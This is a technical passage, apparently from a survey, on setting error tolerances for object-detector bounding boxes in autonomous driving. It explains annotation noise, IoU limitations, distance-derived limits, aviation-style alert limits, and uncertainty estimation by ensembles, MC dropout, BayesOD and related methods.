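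They also collected new boxes by asking people to click on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of each object. These boxes agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' two sets agreed with each other. The researchers then inspected 100 cases in which the new box and the PASCAL box had an IoU between 0.3 and 0.7. They judged the new box better in 21 cases and the PASCAL box better in 23, and could not decide in the other 56, which were mostly small objects. Many of the 100 objects were partly hidden, with a hand, foot or wheel visible some way from the rest. The two boxes for these objects may differ because the annotators disagreed about what to include, not because anyone clicked carelessly.

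Later datasets show similar agreement on clear objects and much less on difficult ones. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) required trainee annotators to exceed an IoU of 0.84 with the reference boxes, close to the expert agreement of 0.88. For lidar data, *LATTE* (2019) found an average IoU of 0.86 between KITTI's boxes and new ones an expert drew. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's behaviour, two annotators averaged an IoU of about 0.89 on faces but only 0.66 and 0.69 on left and right hands. Across all classes, 85.1% of their matched boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, so even this lenient threshold would reject about 15% of one annotator's matched boxes.

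A tolerance close to the annotation noise makes good detectors look bad. If annotated edges scatter around the true edge with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, a detector that always found the true edge would appear to exceed a 5-pixel tolerance 21% of the time. No monitor could predict these apparent failures from the detector's behaviour, and testers would record them as errors the monitor missed.

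Zhang (2022), in *Bounding-box deep calibration for high performance face detection*, found that 26% of 87,476 confident face detections overlapped their annotation with an IoU of only 0.5 to 0.8. After viewing examples, Zhang attributed the low overlap mainly to the annotations. In some pictures both boxes were reasonable, and in others the detector's box fitted the face better. Replacing the suspect annotations with the detector's boxes improved later detectors. But Zhang ran the detector on its own training images, where it should do unusually well, so annotation errors may account for a smaller share of apparent failures on new images.

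Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, measured how disagreement between annotators affects a benchmark score by treating one person's annotations as predictions and another's as the truth. On LVIS, a set of everyday photographs with 1,203 classes, people scored between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100 under COCO's averaging rule, and the best detector scored 66.8. Disagreements about an object's class and about which objects to mark also lower people's scores, so the scores do not measure edge noise alone.

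Testers can reduce the problem by having several people annotate some of the images, then setting the tolerance well above their typical disagreement. Prokhorov and Kalinin suggest keeping the degree of disagreement instead of reducing it to matches and mismatches. Their score penalises each pair of boxes more the further apart they are. It varied widely for two sets of annotations of small acne spots but stayed near its maximum for headings and paragraphs on printed pages. This suggests using a wider relative tolerance for small or blurred objects than for large, sharp ones. However, annotator disagreement only limits what a tester can verify. If a vehicle needs edges accurate to 2 pixels and annotators differ by 4, the requirement should stay at 2 pixels, and the project needs better annotations or a different sensor.

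### Boxes that are too small and boxes that are too large

IoU penalises missing area and excess area in much the same way, although their consequences can be very different. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, consider a vehicle that treats everything outside the predicted boxes as free to drive through. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 by 200 pixels. A prediction that covers only the left 60% of it has an IoU of 0.6 and passes the usual test, but leaves part of the person in space the vehicle treats as free. A box of 160 by 260 pixels with the same centre contains the whole person but fails, with an IoU of only 0.48.

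They therefore call a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the annotated one. To meet this definition, they propose enlarging every prediction by ratios measured on the training images, which in their example are 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. A prediction that was perfect before enlargement would have an IoU of 1 / (1.9 × 1.2), or 0.44, which is too low to count as correct under PASCAL VOC's criterion.

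The researchers' computer proof that the enlarged boxes would cover pedestrians failed until they added the assumption that each annotated box surrounds its pedestrian. Even a measure designed for safety therefore depends on accurate annotations.

Containment also needs an upper limit on the size of the box, because a box around the entire image would contain every pedestrian. In *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) show a leading model placing a "car" box across the whole width of the frame. They warn that such an error could make a vehicle stop abruptly.

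An IoU threshold does not reliably rule out large boxes either. If two equally tall pedestrians, each 100 pixels wide, stand side by side, a box 190 pixels wide can cover one completely and 90% of the other. Its IoU with the first is 100 / 190, or 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.5 it counts as a correct detection of one person. A vehicle that only has to avoid the area may be safe with this box, but one that has to track each person's movement would miss one of them.

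*USC* (2022) describes a direction-aware measure for three-dimensional detectors, part of which compares the predicted and true boxes as seen from above. A prediction gets a full score if its nearest corner is closer to the vehicle than the true box's nearest corner and the front sides of the two boxes do not cross. If the predicted corner is farther away than the true one, the score depends on the ratio of the two distances and on how much of the true box the prediction covers. If the predicted corner is closer but the front sides cross, the score depends only on the share covered. This part of the measure does not penalise a box for being too near, so a developer who also wants to avoid needless braking must limit that error separately.

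People do not judge boxes by IoU alone either. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 70 people and found that they preferred some errors to others with the same IoU. According to *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024), crowd workers who check boxes also accept some with an IoU below 0.5. These preferences may be a good basis for setting the tolerance in a photo-editing tool, but they are not evidence of how much error a vehicle can tolerate.

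For a single edge, a simple alternative is to set two limits, such as at most 3 pixels inside the object and at most 15 outside. The right numbers depend on how the rest of the system uses the edge.

### Deriving a limit from distance

A car with one camera can use the bottom edge of an object's bounding box to estimate how far away the object is. Suppose the camera looks straight ahead from 1.5 metres above flat ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so an object 1 metre tall appears 100 pixels tall from 10 metres away.

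1. A point on the ground at distance Z is 1.5 metres below the camera, so it appears v = 1,000 × 1.5 / Z pixels below the horizon.
2. Rearranging gives Z = 1,500 / v, where v is the gap between the horizon and the bottom of the box.
3. If the box ends ε pixels too high, the estimated distance is 1,500 / (v − ε), which is too far.
4. To keep the estimate at or below a maximum distance Z′, ε must be no more than v − 1,500 / Z′.

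The table applies these steps to three distances. Its last two columns give the largest permissible error in pixels under two possible requirements.

| True distance | Gap v | Estimate if the box ends 5 pixels too high | ε for at most 10% too far | ε for at most 3 metres too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 100 pixels | 15.8 m | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 33.3 m | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 75 m | 2.3 | 1.2 |

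If the bottom edge of the box is 5 pixels too high, the error adds less than a metre to the estimated distance of an object 15 metres away, but 15 metres to that of an object 60 metres away. The direction of the error also matters. If the edge is 5 pixels too low, the object at 60 metres appears to be at 50. The car might then brake early, which is usually less dangerous than braking late.

IoU reflects little of this. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide appears about 28 pixels tall and 8 wide at 60 metres. If the box's only error is that its bottom edge is 5 pixels too high, the IoU is 0.82, which passes KITTI's threshold for cars. The distance, however, is wrong by 15 metres. Shifting the whole box sideways by 5 pixels instead reduces the IoU to 0.25, even though the distance stays correct and the sideways error is only 0.3 metres.

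These tolerances apply only if the detector is the sole source of error. Braking or a bump might tilt the camera by half a degree, which moves the horizon by about 9 pixels, far more than the detector's allowance at 60 metres. If a parked car hides the pedestrian's feet, the bottom of the visible part is a poor guide to distance. An engineer therefore has to divide the total permissible error among the detector, the camera mounting, the road model and other sources, and the detector's share may be only a pixel or two.

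### From braking distance to a limit on the box

The choice between "10% too far" and "3 metres too far" has to come from how the vehicle uses the distance. Feifel and colleagues show one way to start. For a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, they add up the following distances, rounding fractions up to the next metre:

- 12 metres to brake
- 4 metres travelled while the computer processes the image
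- 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car
- 2 metres of spare distance

The total is 22 metres. At that distance, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels tall in their images. They use this pixel height to decide which clearly visible pedestrians are in the foreground, where a missed detection is most dangerous. The same calculation can also supply a limit on how inaccurate a box may be.

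If the car estimated distance from the height of the box, a box that was too short would place the pedestrian too far away. The 2 metres of spare distance would allow for an estimate of 24 metres when the true distance was 22. At 24 metres a pedestrian appears about 174 pixels tall, so the box could be at most 16 pixels too short. However, a person 1.5 metres tall would appear about 22 pixels shorter than one of 1.7 metres at the same distance. Ordinary differences in height would therefore exceed the tolerance even if the detector made no error, which is a good reason not to estimate distance this way.

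The result also depends on the assumed speed and friction. At 50 kilometres an hour, the same formula gives a distance of 45 metres instead of 22, and the pedestrian appears about 93 pixels tall. At 30 kilometres an hour with twice the friction, it gives 16 metres. A single tolerance for all conditions would have to suit the fastest permitted speed and the most slippery road, so it would reject many boxes that are good enough in ordinary driving.

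### Hazard analysis

In safety engineering, such requirements normally come from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues describe the process for a simple factory robot. The analysis produces a plain-language objective that the robot must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this into a rule that a monitor can check by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly.

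The second step is harder when a neural network interprets the scene. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot distinguish the two, so a rule based on the laser alone would stop the car for everything. Camera pixels contain the missing information, but no simple rule on brightness values can express "avoid a collision". The requirement must therefore refer to the network's input, internal values or output, such as the position of the box drawn around a pedestrian.

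Even then, a wrong box does not lead directly to an accident. Other software may combine boxes from many frames, so a single bad box among 20 good ones may have no effect, whereas a small error repeated in every frame may delay braking. Whether an error matters also depends on speed and distance to other vehicles. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain combinations of the two. They suggest using hazard analysis to find these combinations and building monitors specifically for them, but report that nobody had yet tried this for learned perception.

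Setting the tolerance in pixels is also difficult because it depends on the true distance, which is known in testing but not in operation. If a pedestrian is 60 metres away but the distance estimated from the box is 75 metres, a monitor using that estimate would calculate a 10% tolerance of 1.8 pixels instead of 2.3. This is slightly too strict, which is the safer mistake. If the estimate is 50 metres, the monitor would allow 2.7 pixels, which is slightly too lenient.

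Some monitors instead set a limit on overall performance. Yatbaz and colleagues describe methods that estimate a score such as average precision without ground truth and raise an alert when the estimate falls below a threshold. These methods still require a tolerance for individual boxes, because calculating average precision requires a minimum IoU. A threshold on the overall score also does not show which box is wrong, or whether it belongs to the pedestrian directly ahead.

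### Alert limits in satellite navigation

Aviation has a well-developed method for handling continuous errors that the user cannot observe. A satellite-navigation receiver on an aircraft cannot calculate its position error because its true position is unknown. Engineers therefore use two separate quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error that a given manoeuvre can tolerate. The receiver or a supporting system calculates the protection level for the current conditions, as a bound that the actual error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability.

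Suppose the vertical alert limit for an approach is 35 metres. If the protection level is 20 metres, the crew can use the satellite position. If poor satellite geometry raises the protection level to 50 metres, they can't use it, even though the actual error may be only 2 metres. Satellite navigation is then unavailable for that approach but may still be good enough for cruising at altitude, where the limit is much wider. The dangerous case is an actual error of 40 metres with a protection level of 20 metres, because the crew would have no warning.

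For a bounding box, the tolerance ε corresponds to the alert limit. A protection level would be a calculated distance that the edge's error should exceed only with probability δ. If the error is Gaussian with mean zero and σ = 4 pixels, and δ is 1%, the protection level is 10.3 pixels. This exceeds a tolerance of 10 pixels, so the monitor raises an alarm. The rule P(E > ε | x) > δ from the previous section gives the same decision, since the probability of an error above 10 pixels is 1.2%. The two rules always agree if the error distribution is continuous and correct, but a bound in pixels is easier to compare with a distance requirement.

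Separating the two quantities is useful for learned perception because safety engineers can set ε from the vehicle's speed and task, without knowing how the detector works, while machine-learning engineers work on estimating the error. The same detector can have different limits for parking and for motorway driving. A large protection level means only that the system cannot show that the box is good enough, and the box may still be accurate.

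The very small probabilities used in aviation are much harder to reproduce in object detection. Receiver designers can model the main sources of error, such as satellite clocks, atmospheric delays and satellite positions. A receiver also needs only four satellites to calculate its position and time, so a fifth provides a check on the others. A detector working on a single image has no comparable physical model of its own errors and no spare measurements of the same edge.

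Setting a small δ in a formula does not make up for this. With σ = 4 pixels, lowering δ from 1% to one in ten million only raises the Gaussian bound from 10.3 to 21 pixels. But a detector that occasionally merges two pedestrians makes errors of 50 pixels or more far too often for a Gaussian distribution with σ = 4. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that errors exceed the bound less than once in ten million cases, engineers would need about 30 million independent boxes without a violation. Successive video frames would not be independent, because they show nearly the same scene. The annotations would also have to be accurate enough to reveal each violation.

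## How do ensembles and Bayesian neural networks measure the uncertainty of a box?

The calculations so far assumed that the standard deviation σ of an edge's error was known, but an ordinary detector does not output σ. It outputs one number per coordinate, such as 102 for the left edge, and does not indicate whether the true edge is likely to be within 2 pixels or 20. The methods below replace that number with a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible positions of the true edge.

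A single network can learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image. Estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not learned, usually takes several networks or several variations of one.

### A network that outputs a variance

An engineer can give the detector a second output for each coordinate, so that it predicts a variance σ² as well as a mean position μ. Nobody can annotate the variance of an edge, but Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, explain that the network can learn it from the annotated positions alone. The usual training loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one edge with annotated position y, and leaving out a constant, it is

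L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A large σ reduces the first term, which contains the error, but increases the second. The table gives the loss for two errors at three values of σ.

| Predicted σ | Loss if the error is 2 pixels | Loss if the error is 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| 10 pixels | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 50 pixels | 3.9 | 3.9 |

For a single edge, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. The error on a new image is unknown, but the network can learn which kinds of image tend to produce large errors. If the errors on half-hidden pedestrians have a root mean square of 10 pixels, the network minimises its total loss on them by outputting σ = 10.

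The variance also changes how much the network learns from each example. During training, an example pulls the predicted position towards the annotation with a strength of |y − μ| / σ². An error of 10 pixels gives a pull of 2.5 if σ is 2, but only 0.1 if σ is 10. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation. It limits the effect of bad annotations, such as boxes drawn too large, because the network can assign them a high variance. It can also make the network learn too little from difficult objects whose annotations are correct.

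The loss also penalises a σ that is too small more than one that is too large. For an error of 10 pixels, a σ that is five times too small adds 10.4 to the lowest possible loss, while one that is five times too large adds only 1.1. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, found that two of three detectors trained with this loss predicted wide distributions even for accurate boxes. The two were RetinaNet and DETR, a detector that outputs one box per object without non-maximum suppression. They propose the energy score as an alternative loss. It is the average distance from the annotated box to random boxes drawn from the predicted distribution, minus half the average distance between those random boxes. The energy score penalises unnecessarily wide distributions more heavily than the original loss does.

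Neither loss helps with errors that are rare in training. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn to adjust candidate boxes mainly from candidates that already have an IoU of 0.5 to 0.9 with an object. Harakeh and Waslander found that outside this range the predicted uncertainty no longer reflected the quality of the box. A monitor with a minimum IoU of 0.5 needs the estimate most for boxes below 0.5, which are rare in the training of these detectors.

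A predicted variance also does little to reveal unfamiliar scenes. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate the distance to each pixel in outdoor photographs. The network predicted its aleatoric variance, and they measured its epistemic variance with Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation to a Bayesian neural network. When they tested it on indoor photographs, the average aleatoric variance hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.46, while the epistemic variance rose from 2.8 to 4.9. When they trained it on only a quarter of the outdoor photographs and tested it outdoors, the aleatoric variance stayed at about 0.5 but the epistemic variance rose to 7.7.

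### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine a network's output. Many other sets would fit the training images about as well but might place a box around an overturned truck quite differently. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all these sets.

1. The engineer chooses a prior p(θ), which gives the probability of each set of weights θ before training. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight.
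2. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D). Weights that explain the annotations well become more probable.
3. For a new image x, the predictive distribution is p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ, an average over every possible network, weighted by the posterior.

If the image resembles the training data, all the probable networks should place the edge in nearly the same position. Otherwise they may disagree, which widens the predictive distribution.

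Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a detector, because the denominator p(D) is an integral over every combination of weights. Trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and a detector has millions of weights. The network's nonlinear layers also rule out an exact formula for the integral.

Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior. Variational inference, one family of these methods, picks a simple type of distribution, such as a separate Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, note that networks trained this way have twice as many parameters and take longer to train. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, warn that a prior chosen for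 convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainties, and that even exact Bayesian averaging might not cope with data unlike the training set.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example, which discourages the network from memorising the training data. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same image through the network T times. Each pass switches off different units and so gives a slightly different box. The average box is the prediction, and the variance of the boxes estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani justify this by proving that training with dropout is a form of variational inference for a statistical model called a deep Gaussian process.

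Their formula for the total variance adds a constant for noise in the data. Weiss and Tonella point out that a monitor can ignore this constant, because adding it to every variance does not change their order. This works only if the monitor just ranks boxes. A monitor that uses σ to calculate the probability that the error exceeds a tolerance ε needs the constant, because leaving it out makes every box look safer than it is.

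The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but prediction is slow. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels, and running it 50 times often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. Prediction is much faster if only the last few layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then run only once. Gal and Ghahramani suggest running the passes in parallel, but Weiss and Tonella object that devices with limited resources may not be able to.

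Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, yet engineers often set the dropout rate, the share of units to switch off, without reference to the data. Raising the rate for the passes will usually spread the boxes further apart, even though what the network has learned hasn't changed.

### Deep ensembles

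An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default. All of them learn from the same images, but they start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, so their final weights differ. A traditional way to make the networks differ more is to train each on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

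Each member outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. The ensemble's predictive distribution is an equal mixture of the members' Gaussians.

| Method | Training | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a variance output | Once, with a modified loss | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Once, with dropout | 10 to 50 in the studies here |
| Deep ensemble | Once per member | 1 per member, usually 5 in total |

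An ensemble also has to store every member, which can be a problem on a vehicle's computer. But it needs no special layers, and Weiss and Tonella cite several comparisons in which ensembles estimated uncertainty better than Monte Carlo dropout.

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal only errors they do not share. If the annotators routinely included pedestrians' shadows in their boxes, all five members would learn to place the lower edge too low, and their predictions would agree closely. Adding members would not help, because they would learn from the same annotations.

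### Adding the variances together

Dropout passes and ensemble members both yield several means μₘ and variances σₘ². The variance of the whole mixture has two parts:

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The average predicted variance estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the members' predicted means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If five members place a left edge at 98, 100, 101, 103 and 108 pixels, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric estimate is 9 and the epistemic estimate is 11.6.

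1. The average position is 510 / 5 = 102.
2. The members differ from it by −4, −2, −1, 1 and 6 pixels. The squares of these differences add up to 58, so the variance of the means is 58 / 5 = 11.6.
3. The average predicted variance is 9, so the total is 20.6, and the standard deviation is about 4.5 pixels.

More than half of the variance comes from disagreement, which suggests that suitable training images could make this prediction more certain. Weiss and Tonella describe an ensemble's uncertainty as the average of the predicted variances, which would be only 9 here, but the formula from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also includes the disagreement.

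Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Kendall and Gal found that when a network models only one of them, that estimate partly compensates for the missing one. A high predicted variance may therefore reflect a lack of training data as well as a blurred edge.

For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This works well for the five members above, where the probability that the true edge is more than 5 pixels from 102 is 28% under the mixture and 27% under the single Gaussian.

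The single Gaussian works less well when the members fall into separate groups. Suppose four members place the edge at 100 and one, which has treated two pedestrians differently from the others, places it at 130, again with variances of 9. The average is 106, where no member places the edge. The probability that this average is wrong by more than 10 pixels is 27% under the mixture but 42% under the single Gaussian. The approximation therefore overestimates the risk here, but the edge it gives is also probably wrong. A monitor can avoid this by keeping the individual predictions.

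### From one edge to a whole detection

For these calculations, every member's prediction must refer to the same edge of the same object. Each member outputs a list of boxes, and these lists may differ in length and order. Before computing any spread, the monitor must therefore work out which boxes refer to the same object, usually by grouping those whose IoU exceeds a threshold.

Grouping boxes by overlap can hide disagreement between ensemble members. If four members agree on a box 20 pixels wide and the fifth places the same box 8 pixels to the right, the IoU is 12 / 28, or 0.43. With a minimum IoU of 0.5, the fifth box forms a separate group, and the remaining four appear to agree perfectly. With a lower minimum, boxes around two neighbouring pedestrians can end up in one group, and the distance between the pedestrians is then counted as uncertainty.

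Some ensemble members may not detect the object. If three of five members output identical boxes and the other two output none, the spread is zero even though the members disagree about whether there is an object. *CertainNet* (Gasperini, Haug and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person in a dark area or climbing into a car in an unusual pose. The detector may have fairly low uncertainty about where the person would be but high uncertainty about whether there is a person. A monitor therefore needs one score for existence and another for position.

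CertainNet produces such separate scores in a single pass. It builds on CenterNet, which predicts a box at every point of a coarse grid and keeps the boxes at the most promising points. CertainNet compares each chosen box with the boxes at neighbouring points. If the chosen box is 50 pixels wide and three equally weighted neighbours are 46, 50 and 54 pixels wide, the root-mean-square difference is 3.3 pixels, so the width uncertainty is 6.5% of the chosen width. The uncertainty in position depends on how sharply the detector's score peaks at the object's centre. CertainNet is much faster than an ensemble, but the neighbouring boxes come from the same weights and nearly the same pixels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained networks.

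The errors in a box's four coordinates are also often related, and a covariance matrix records this. It is a 4 × 4 table with the four variances on the diagonal and a measure of how each pair of errors varies together in the other cells.

Suppose the left and right edges of a box each have a standard deviation of 4 pixels. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the box's width is 5.7 pixels and that of its centre is 2.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the width's standard deviation falls to 1.8 and the centre's rises to 3.9. Assuming independence in this second case would greatly overstate the uncertainty of the width and understate that of the centre.

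### BayesOD

*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) addresses several of these problems by keeping the overlapping boxes that a detector normally deletes before producing its final list. Earlier dropout methods compared only the final boxes. By that stage, non-maximum suppression has deleted all but one of the overlapping boxes on each object, along with the information they could have provided about the object's position.

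1. It runs RetinaNet ten times with dropout on. Each candidate box has a fixed starting position, so its ten versions need no matching.
2. For each candidate, it averages the ten predicted boxes. It calculates a full 4 × 4 covariance matrix from their spread and adds the average of the covariance matrices that the network predicts.
3. It can combine this result with prior knowledge about where objects are likely to be. The researchers had no such knowledge for their images, so they used a prior that carries almost no information.
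4. It picks the candidate with the highest class score and groups it with the other candidates that overlap it, using an IoU threshold of 0.5.
5. It merges the group into one box, giving more weight to candidates with less uncertainty.

For a single coordinate, the merging step adds the inverses of the candidates' variances. Suppose three candidates place a left edge at 100, 104 and 106 pixels, with variances of 16, 16 and 8. The inverses are 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.125, which add up to 0.25, so the merged variance is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The merged position is the average weighted by these inverses, 104 pixels.

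The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent given the true box, which is doubtful because neighbouring candidates cover many of the same pixels and come from the same network. By the formula, ten candidates with a standard deviation of 4 pixels each would merge into a box with a standard deviation of 1.3 pixels. If all ten shared the same error, the merged box's standard deviation would still be 4 pixels.

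The merged variance also does not depend on how far apart the candidates are. If the three edges had been at 80, 104 and 116 pixels, with the same variances, the result would still be 104 with a variance of 4. In the ensemble formula, this disagreement would increase the variance. BayesOD includes disagreement between dropout passes but not between candidates.

Harakeh and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered, and tested each version on COCO. They measured how well the box uncertainty separated correct detections from false ones at an IoU of 0.5. Their measure averages the share of correct detections rejected and the share of false detections accepted, at the uncertainty threshold that makes this average lowest. It is 0% if the uncertainty separates the two groups perfectly and 50% if it doesn't separate them at all.

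| Version of BayesOD | Lowest average error |
|---|---|
| Full design | 30.2% |
| Network's predicted covariance only, one pass | 29.0% |
| Dropout covariance only | 35.9% |
| Predicted coordinates treated as independent | 30.7% |
| Non-maximum suppression instead of merging | 43.2% |

Merging made by far the largest difference, even though its independence assumption is doubtful. This is possibly because clear objects attract many good candidates, each of which lowers the merged variance, so the size of the group may itself be a useful signal. Dropout did not help. The version that ran once without it separated detections slightly better than the full design, and Harakeh and colleagues conclude that dropout may be a poor way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in detectors. Dropout also accounts for most of BayesOD's running time, since methods that use ten passes ran about four times slower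 than those that use one.

### The probability that the IoU is too low

If the tolerance is a minimum IoU τ, an engineer needs the probability that the box's IoU falls below τ. This probability has no simple formula like the one for a single edge, because IoU depends on all four coordinates at once, but random sampling can estimate it.

1. Draw 1,000 boxes from the predictive distribution, using the full covariance matrix. Each is a possible position of the true box.
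2. Calculate the IoU between each of these boxes and the box that the detector actually reports.
3. Count how many of the 1,000 values are below τ. The share is the estimated probability of a localisation failure.

Suppose a reported box is 100 pixels wide, its top and bottom edges are exactly right, and its left and right edges each have σ = 10 pixels. If the two errors are always equal, the box can only shift sideways, and the IoU is below 0.7 whenever the shift exceeds 17.6 pixels. This has a probability of 7.8%, so about 78 of the 1,000 samples should fail. If the two errors are independent, their effects on the IoU often partly cancel out, and the probability is only about 3%. With an alarm threshold δ of 5%, the monitor would reject the box in the first case and accept it in the second. Correlations can therefore matter a lot when a monitor has to compute an actual probability, even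 though they made little difference to how BayesOD ranked detections.

For an ensemble, the monitor can pick a member at random before drawing each box, which preserves any separate groups of predictions. Sampling takes little computation because the network does not have to run again. Harakeh and Waslander draw 1,000 boxes for every object during training to calculate the energy score, and report very little extra computing time. But 1,000 samples are too few to estimate very small probabilities, since a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would usually not appear among them.

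The result also assumes that there is a real object for the box to match. If only three of five members detected anything, an engineer might put the probability of an object at roughly 60%. Multiplying this by a 92% chance of a sufficient IoU gives about a 55% chance that the detection is correct.

### Recent detectors and finished detectors

*An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds variances to the boxes predicted by DETR-family detectors. These detectors output one box per object, so there are no overlapping boxes to merge. The modified network predicts a Gaussian for the centre's two coordinates, the width and the height, and treats the four as independent for simplicity. The sum of the four variances, which the paper calls the Bayes risk, is the lowest expected squared error that any prediction could achieve if the predicted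 distribution were right. The network uses this sum internally to give less weight to uncertain boxes. It has no distribution over its weights, so it is not a Bayesian neural network and does not measure epistemic uncertainty separately.

Chen and colleagues represent the annotated box, like the predicted one, as a Gaussian, with variances equal to a quarter of its squared width and a quarter of its squared height. One part of the loss measures the distance between the two Gaussians. They prove that this distance falls to zero as the predicted variances approach those of the annotated box and the predicted variances of the other two coordinates approach zero. On its own, this part of the loss would give a wide object a large variance however accurately the detector placed it. Other parts of the training also affect the variances, but an engineer should check the variances against actual errors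 before using them in a monitor.

All the methods so far require control over how the detector is built or trained. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, consider a manufacturer that has finished testing a detector for safety and can no longer change it, which rules out retraining. Averaging dropout passes is also unsuitable, because the spread describes the averaged box, not the one the approved detector outputs.

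Zhang and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained network's weights. The less the training loss rises when a weight changes, the less the training data constrain that weight, and the wider the Gaussian is in that direction. Storing this information for every pair of weights would take too much memory, so they use a compressed version, in most tests for the final layers only.

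1. Before the detector goes into use, they compute the Gaussian from the training data.
2. For each new scene, they run the unchanged detector and keep its boxes.
3. They run it ten more times, each time changing the weights by a tiny amount drawn at random from the Gaussian.
4. They divide each change in a box by the size of the step, which shows how far the box would move under a full-sized change, and calculate a covariance matrix for each box from the ten results.

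The steps are so small that the detector should output the same boxes in the same order, which avoids the matching problem. The number of passes stays at 11 regardless of the number of boxes. In tests on a lidar detector with an average of 97 boxes per scene, the method took 542 milliseconds per scene, compared with 10.6 seconds for a version that directly calculates the effect of the weights on each output. Even 542 milliseconds is a long time for a moving car, which travels more than 7 metres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour.

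The method measures only epistemic uncertainty, so it does not directly estimate the ambiguity when a van hides a pedestrian's legs. It describes each three-dimensional box by nine numbers, including its size, direction and speed, and adds their variances to get one score. This score mixes squares of metres, angles and speeds, so it depends on the units. A covariance matrix for the position alone would be easier to compare with a tolerance. For the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance at an IoU of 0.4 to separate accurate boxes from inaccurate ones.

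### Coordinates as bins or tokens

Some models treat box regression as classification. They divide the width and height of the image into narrow bins and choose one bin for each coordinate. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, often write coordinates as tokens, the units from which they build text. Visual grounding is the task of finding the object that a phrase such as "the red cup on the left" refers to.

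*Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents each box as 12 tokens, with three digits for each of its four coordinates. Each token specifies the axis, the decimal place and the digit, so there are 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 token types. Three digits allow 1,000 positions along each axis. If these cover an image 2,000 pixels wide, each step is 2 pixels.

A model that chooses among bins gives a probability for every possible position, without assuming a Gaussian. The distribution can have two peaks, one for each plausible edge. Unlike a classifier, however, such a model has no obvious probability of error. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for a left edge, in bins 2 pixels apart.

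| Position in pixels | 208 | 210 | 212 | 214 | 216 | 218 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The model predicts 212. If only that bin counts as correct, the probability of error is 65%. If the neighbouring bins also count, it is 20%, and if two bins on either side count, it is 5%. Making the bins half as wide would split each probability between two bins, so the highest might fall to about 18%, even though the uncertainty about the edge's position would be the same. The probability of the predicted bin therefore depends on the bin width, and someone has to decide how many neighbouring bins count as correct.

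Token probabilities can be misleading when coordinates are written as digits, because nearby positions can have very different spellings. The first digit has a probability of 50% whether a model splits its probability equally between 199 and 200, which are one step apart, or between 150 and 250, which are 100 steps apart. A monitor should therefore not use token probabilities directly. It can have the model generate the box several times, convert the digits to numbers and measure their spread in pixels, as it would for an ensemble.

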